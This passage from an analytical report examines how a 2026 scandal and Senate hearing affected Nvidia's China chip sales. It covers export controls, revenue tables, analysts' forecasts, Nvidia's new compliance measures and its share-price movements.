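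Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for many everyday uses, but much less easily for training the most advanced models. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, makes the Ascend line of AI processors. Cambricon is a smaller Chinese competitor.

Inference, which means running a trained model, is the easier job to move to new chips because a company can switch one service and leave the rest alone. In June 2026, Huawei and a provincial unit of the state-owned operator China Mobile tested an Ascend inference system on a live telecoms network. They designed the system for long inputs, where the H200 has an advantage because it moves data quickly between processor and memory. Global Times gives no speeds or costs, so its report shows that the system could run but not that it matched Nvidia's.

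Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for months. Developers need fast connections between the chips and have to adapt software they wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A failure that would be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot can interrupt an entire training run.

Chen, the most useful of the experts in Global Times, acknowledges this. In November he estimated that Chinese companies could keep their current operations going for six to twelve months on the H20s and H200s they already had. They would run into difficulty when they needed bigger clusters to train their next flagship models, which by his estimate would be between May and November 2027.

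His concession is in tension with his claim that further restrictions are unlikely to derail China's progress. He also says Washington is going to great lengths "merely to buy itself some time". Many American supporters of the controls would accept that description, because they want to delay China while American developers move ahead.

Independent evidence suggests demand for Nvidia's chips is still strong. *Компании Китая опасаются ограничений доступа к чипам Nvidia со стороны США* (2026), a 20 November report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ that cites Channel News Asia, says Chinese technology companies feared losing access and were reassessing their plans. The university's H200 purchase also suggests strong demand. So does the smuggling, because few people would risk prison to smuggle a chip if buyers could get an equally good one from Huawei.

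James nevertheless concluded in August that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia and that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. Huawei can win most sales even while its customers prefer Nvidia chips, because the US and Chinese governments together keep so many of those chips out. Limited Chinese production also sustains demand for Nvidia's chips.

State media are therefore probably right that tighter American controls will push more developers towards Chinese chips. Chen plausibly explains that once developers have adapted their software to Huawei's hardware, they have less reason to return to Nvidia. But Beijing's import limits also push developers towards Chinese chips, so Washington is responsible for only part of the shift and of Nvidia's lost business. The claim that buyers in other countries will also turn away from American technology is less well supported, because Global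 Times names no customer outside China that has done so.

### Did Beijing change anything after the hearing?

China had shown no public sign of reacting by 8 December. Nobody had reported a new instruction to Chinese buyers, a new restriction on Nvidia or the release of the chips in Hong Kong. When Reuters asked Guo on 4 December whether Huang's remarks would affect China's attitude to Nvidia, he did not answer that part of the question.

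Beijing may be waiting for the final text of the defence bill, which the Senate had not yet passed, because responding to that would make more sense than responding to three hours of testimony. If China wants to retaliate against Nvidia, it could revive the antitrust case without writing new rules. If it instead lets in the chips from Hong Kong, that would suggest that the shortage of computing power had become more urgent than protecting Huawei.

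## What did analysts expect for Nvidia's China business?

Nvidia had little business left to lose in mainland China by the time Jensen Huang testified. It had stopped shipping H200s there, and its revenue forecast for the quarter to January 2027 included no AI processor sales to the country. Analysts who expected further damage were mostly thinking of licences Nvidia might want later and of South-East Asia, where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely. Jason Hsu of the investment firm Rayliant Global Advisors put the possible impact at up to 20 percent but did not explain what the percentage measured.

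### How did Nvidia's sales to China dry up?

In early 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and supply orders it no longer needed, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025 November 2025* (2025), a summary of the company's quarterly filing. Officials later granted some licences, but by November Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under them.

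According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call with investors, geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors prevented large H20 orders. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that the company's sales of data centre chips to China had fallen to essentially zero. An American licence was therefore not enough to bring the business back.

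The more powerful H200 gave Nvidia a second chance, which lasted less than a year:

| Date | What happened to H200 sales |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy H200s |
| January 2026 | A Commerce rule caps sales of each chip to China at half its American sales |
| March 2026 | Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren ask Commerce to pause the licences |
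| August 2026 | The first H200s reach ByteDance and Tencent, under Beijing's own import limits |
| Mid-November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China, although its licences still allow it |

Nvidia had kept China out of its forecasts even while the H200 looked promising. In August it forecast about $108.0 billion in revenue for the quarter to October, assuming none from data centre processors in China. It reported $115.8 billion for that quarter. On 17 November it forecast $130.0 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3 percent, on the same assumption, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement.

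Nvidia's forecast of zero for China therefore predates the scandal by at least two months, so the hearings did not cause it. Because the forecast already assumes zero, a complete ban on selling AI processors to China would not lower it, but would remove the chance of exceeding it.

The value of that chance is hard to estimate. Associated Press' *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang’s bruising week* (2026) describes the Chinese AI market as worth $50 billion, the same figure Huang gave in November 2025 for Nvidia's yearly opportunity there. If its latest forecast is right, Nvidia is on course for about $424 billion in revenue in its current fiscal year, so $50 billion would add roughly 12 percent.

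But Huang was talking about a market open to more competitive chips than the H20, with customers free to buy them. In July 2026 Beijing was considering letting in fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would have brought in at most $6 billion, or about 1.4 percent of Nvidia's yearly revenue. Giving up the H200 probably cost Nvidia closer to that than to Huang's $50 billion.

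### How much does Nvidia earn from Chinese customers?

Nvidia's latest annual accounts show $19.7 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. The figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces the filing. Nvidia names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, and fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026.

| Customers' headquarters | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
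|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.5 billion | $77.5 billion | $149.6 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.9 billion | $23.6 billion | $42.3 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $12.3 billion | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Everywhere else | $2.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
| **Total** | **$60.9 billion** | **$130.5 billion** | **$215.9 billion** |
| China's share | 20 percent | 19 percent | 9 percent |

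China's share halved in a single year, partly because sales there fell but mainly because American customers bought so much more.

Nvidia had $19.7 billion in revenue from Chinese customers in a fiscal year when its data centre sales to China dwindled to almost nothing. The total was that high partly because the year began before the H20 needed a licence. It also covers other products, such as graphics cards for gamers, and can include chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad, because Nvidia sorts revenue by where a customer has its headquarters, not where the chips go.

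Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia sorted revenue by billing location, which could be just as misleading. Suppose the Singapore branch of a Chinese internet company orders servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer and installs them in Malaysia for engineers in Beijing to use remotely. Nvidia now records its chip sale under Taiwan because the manufacturer is its customer. It would previously have recorded the sale wherever the manufacturer had its invoices sent. Neither method would put the sale under Malaysia, where the chips are, or China, where the users are.

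Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by customer headquarters would not have shown investors or senators how much it depended on Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Reuters reported that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia earned only $8.7 billion in fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined from all customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. Some of Megaspeed's contracts may never have led to deliveries, and servers contain parts from other companies. Even so, much of what Megaspeed bought probably appears in Nvidia's accounts under the home countries of the server makers.

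### What would losing Asian sales cost?

Losing every Chinese customer would have cut Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue by about 9 percent. The filing does not give a figure for South-East Asia, so the calculation below uses Taiwan as a stand-in for other Asian sales. Taiwanese manufacturers build many of the servers that data centres in the region buy. The shares of 10 and 25 percent are assumptions, not forecasts.

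| Scenario, using fiscal 2026 revenue | Revenue lost | Revenue left | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers based in China | $19.7 billion | $196.3 billion | 9.1 percent |
| The same, plus 10 percent of Taiwan | $23.9 billion | $192.0 billion | 11.1 percent |
| The same, plus 25 percent of Taiwan | $30.3 billion | $185.7 billion | 14.0 percent |

These figures probably overstate the damage. They assume that Nvidia would lose even its gaming card sales in China, which lawmakers have not focused on, and that nobody else would buy the chips. In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that cloud companies had sold out of computing power and that it could not get enough supplies. If that is still true, Nvidia could sell many of the chips meant for China elsewhere and might lose very little revenue.

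The calculation is also out of date because Nvidia has grown so fast. Its revenue in the two quarters to October 2026 was $212.0 billion, only about $4 billion less than in all of fiscal 2026. The collapse of the H20 and H200 business suggests that sales to Chinese customers have not kept pace. If they haven't, China's share is now well under 9 percent.

### Why did Huang still want to sell older chips to China?

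Huang told the senators that America does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. He added in his written testimony that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Together these principles make a case for selling China older chips, because Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's products while American developers stayed a generation or more ahead. Huang openly supported such sales at the hearing.

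The January rule on H200s already follows something like this approach, since it caps Chinese purchases. But Huang's second principle is easy to satisfy. The United States could have twice as many chips as China and still have sold China enough to train a powerful military AI system. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, wanted something much stricter. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut".

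The supply problem creates another difficulty for Huang. When Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, filling Chinese orders may use manufacturing capacity or memory that American customers would have wanted. Nvidia could respond by showing that older chips don't require the same supplies.

Mollman and Feldman reported that Senator Katie Britt accused Huang of arrogance rather than naivety. The distinction matters for older chips because the licences rely on Nvidia to know its customers and tell the government when something looks wrong. An arrogant chief executive may ignore a briefing that a naive one could learn from. Huang claimed something closer to naivety, writing that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA’s place in geopolitics".

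Huang's testimony doesn't seem to have won over many senators. Zvi (2026), a critic of Nvidia's chip sales to China, argues in *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* that Huang needed to show humility and instead antagonised the Senate further. The senators' comments after the hearing broadly support this view.

### What did the analysts predict?

The forecasts differ more in which part of the business they concern than in whether they are optimistic.

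| Expected effect | Who expected it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter restrictions on sales to China | Dylan Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | 12 November |
| Slower licensing | Shaoyu Yuan, New York University | 4 December |
| Less business in South-East Asia | Jing Yang, The Information | 4 December |
| Loss of overseas business, with an impact of up to 20 percent | Jason Hsu, Rayliant Global Advisors | 2 December |
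| More risk from Washington than from weak demand | Sarah Bianchi, Evercore | 30 November |

Some analysts' comments were more about politics than sales. "The knives are going to get sharpened," a Wall Street analyst said in CBS News' *Nvidia faces even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing* (2026). That is a fair prediction about Congress, but Nvidia can still sell every chip it makes despite political trouble in Washington.

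Yuan, an assistant professor at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, told the Associated Press that Nvidia's credibility on national security and its credibility in business had become the same thing, and that "political damage is going to gradually turn into business damage". He expected longer licence reviews to be part of that damage.

Longer reviews would hurt Nvidia even if officials eventually approved every application, because a Chinese developer planning a data centre might choose Huawei rather than wait months for an answer, and older chips lose value during the delay. For now, Nvidia is not shipping H200s to China, so slower licensing there would not cost it any revenue. Yuan's prediction matters more for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Commerce added licence requirements for certain advanced chips in November.

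*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, predicted that restrictions on China would tighten much faster because Huang, the biggest opponent of those restrictions, had gone. He returned eleven days later, which removed that reason, but the prediction has held up well. Commerce tightened its rules four days after the paper was published, and congressional leaders have since agreed to put three chip bills into the defence bill. Lawmakers' anger apparently mattered more than whether Huang was there to lobby them.

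*The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the most important question for Chinese technology companies is whether Huang will still support their AI ambitions when he returns. Judging by his testimony, he still wants to sell to them, but he has much less influence in Congress than he had a year ago.

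*Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) describes a podcast with Yang, who is The Information's Asia bureau chief and not a financial analyst. She discussed how export controls and the new rule on remote access were closing loopholes in South-East Asia. She also discussed a $7.5 billion gap in the trail of chips that points to intermediaries besides Megaspeed.

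A crackdown on smuggling may be the most serious threat to Nvidia's revenue, because the company earns money on a chip whether or not the buyer later diverts it. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have ended up in China. The estimate is hard to check because it comes from the firm's own model of chip production. If it is roughly right, some of Nvidia's growth in the rest of Asia has been Chinese demand, which would disappear if the smuggling stopped.

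Chinese demand would not disappear if the loopholes closed. Leong's summary describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot as having more money than available computing power to spend it on. But Nvidia could not legally meet that demand without licences, so the money would probably go to Huawei or stay unspent.

Hsu gave his estimate in a Bloomberg interview the day before Huang's Senate hearing. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia May Lose Overseas Business as Congressional Scrutiny Intensifies* (2026), he was describing an extreme case in which Nvidia lost access to almost all its overseas markets. He did not say whether the 20 percent referred to revenue, contracts or something else.

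If Hsu meant revenue, the 20 percent figure doesn't match Nvidia's accounts in any simple way. Customers headquartered outside the United States supplied 31 percent of fiscal 2026 revenue, so losing them all would reduce revenue by far more than 20 percent. The figure makes more sense if Hsu assumed that Nvidia would keep its sales to American data centres through Taiwanese server makers. He may instead have meant the share price. The 20 percent is a poor forecast of lost sales because it describes a worst case, and Congress has not proposed anything that would close almost all of Nvidia's foreign markets.

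Hsu also predicted, more usefully, that Congress would take a long time and that Nvidia might have to abandon overseas deals before lawmakers finished. Nvidia's decision to stop H200 shipments fits this prediction, because the company gave up lawful sales before anyone forced it to. Hsu saw no risk in Huang's return.

Stricter compliance checks should add little direct cost. Even an extra $1 billion a year, a deliberately high assumption, would be less than a quarter of one percent of Nvidia's expected revenue this year. The company expects its operating expenses to rise from $9.2 billion to about $11.0 billion this quarter, but these also include research and salaries, and the quarter is a week longer than usual. Nvidia would probably lose more from sales it delays or refuses because of the checks than it would spend on the staff who carry them out.

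Two weeks before the hearings, many stock analysts seemed to expect little change. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia After Jensen Huang* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg podcast of 13 November, said that analysts had yet to downgrade Nvidia and that only one recommended selling its shares. The reporters on the podcast argued that Nvidia's chips, software and queue of customers would outlast Huang. But analysts rate the whole company, so an analyst could expect Nvidia to lose China for good and still recommend the shares. The ratings also predate the Commerce rules of 16 November and Huang's testimony.

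24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia and Washington Risk* (2026) reports that Bianchi, who follows Washington policy for the investment bank Evercore, considered Washington a bigger risk to Nvidia than weak demand, with Warren about to lead the Banking Committee. She also expected delays of 10 to 20 percent in building AI data centres, and named Texas, Ohio, Georgia and New Mexico as the states with rules to watch. Those delays are unrelated to China, but American customers supply 69 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so trouble building data centres at home could cost it more than anything Congress does about chips for China.

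### Can Nvidia's new compliance measures protect the business?

Nvidia's new measures could help it win back trust, but their success depends heavily on what the new staff are allowed to do. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created the senior jobs of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The board has also set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Huang is making the chief security officer report directly to him, and he promised stronger physical security, cybersecurity and training.

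The intelligence job addresses an obvious weakness, the poor checks on Megaspeed. Someone hired to investigate customers might have questioned how a company without revenue could afford so many chips.

A chief compliance officer would be most useful if they could stop a sale over the sales department's objections and had to warn server makers about a blocked customer. Huang did not describe the officer's powers in his written testimony. The board committee could provide some independence from him, although its members sit on the board that rehired him.

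### How could Fleet Intelligence find a missing chip?

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's software for detecting and preventing chip smuggling. Huang said the company had already deployed it, but he did not explain in his written testimony how it works.

In general, location software can use the time a message takes to travel to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted computer sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in fibre-optic cables travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer within five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but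 can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster.

Any software of this kind has serious limits:

- **It only works where somebody runs it.** A smuggler can refuse to install it or disconnect the chip. Nvidia announced tracking software on 30 November for only some foreign customers.
- **It can't detect remote access.** The chip never leaves its declared site, so it passes every check.
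- **It comes too late for many chips.** Smuggled machines that never ran the software won't start reporting their location now.

The refusals could still be useful. According to general counsel Tim Teter, Nvidia blocked Megaspeed because it refused an inspection. If Nvidia made the software a condition of sale, it could identify customers that refused before the chips left the factory. If the software stays optional, honest customers may install it but smugglers won't, so Nvidia would mostly get information about chips that hadn't gone missing.

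Making the software compulsory also has a commercial cost. China's cyberspace regulator has already summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese buyers would be unlikely to welcome software that reports to an American company. Customers in other countries might object to sharing details of their data centres. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is probably true, but Nvidia can decide whom to supply and on what conditions.

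### How did Nvidia's share price react?

Nvidia's shares fell sharply during the scandal and rose sharply when Huang came back. Other events happened at the same time, so these price changes do not show what investors thought about China.

| When (2026) | Reported movement | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Early October to mid-November | Six weekly falls in a row | The first report about Alice Huang came only on 29 October |
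| 11 November | Down 8 to 9 percent after hours | Reports of a second affair, and of a board meeting to replace Huang |
| After the results of 17 November | Down about 13 percent | The board ruled out Huang's return; Nvidia forecast lower profit margins |
| 23 November | Up 31.5 percent | The board reinstated Huang |

The six weekly falls were the longest run since 2012, according to *Nvidia succession turmoil* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article that cites Reuters. At least three of those weeks ended before the affair became public, so the scandal can't explain the whole decline.

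Investors also disagreed about what losing Huang would mean. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Faces CEO Crisis* (2026) summarises a CNBC programme from 11 November. On it, Dan Ives said Huang's removal could clear the air and lift the shares to $225, while Dan Niles saw support only at around $145. Neither view was mainly about China.

The fall after the November results is especially hard to interpret. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) links it to the results, leadership changes and an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia had also forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, would fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. Investors could have sold for any of these reasons without considering H200s.

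Fortune valued Nvidia at $4.5 trillion in November 2025, and AsiaOne valued it at $3.6 trillion on 1 December 2026, although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in between. The jump in its shares on Huang's return probably had little to do with regaining Chinese sales, because Nvidia had just given up the H200 there and did not announce that it would start again.
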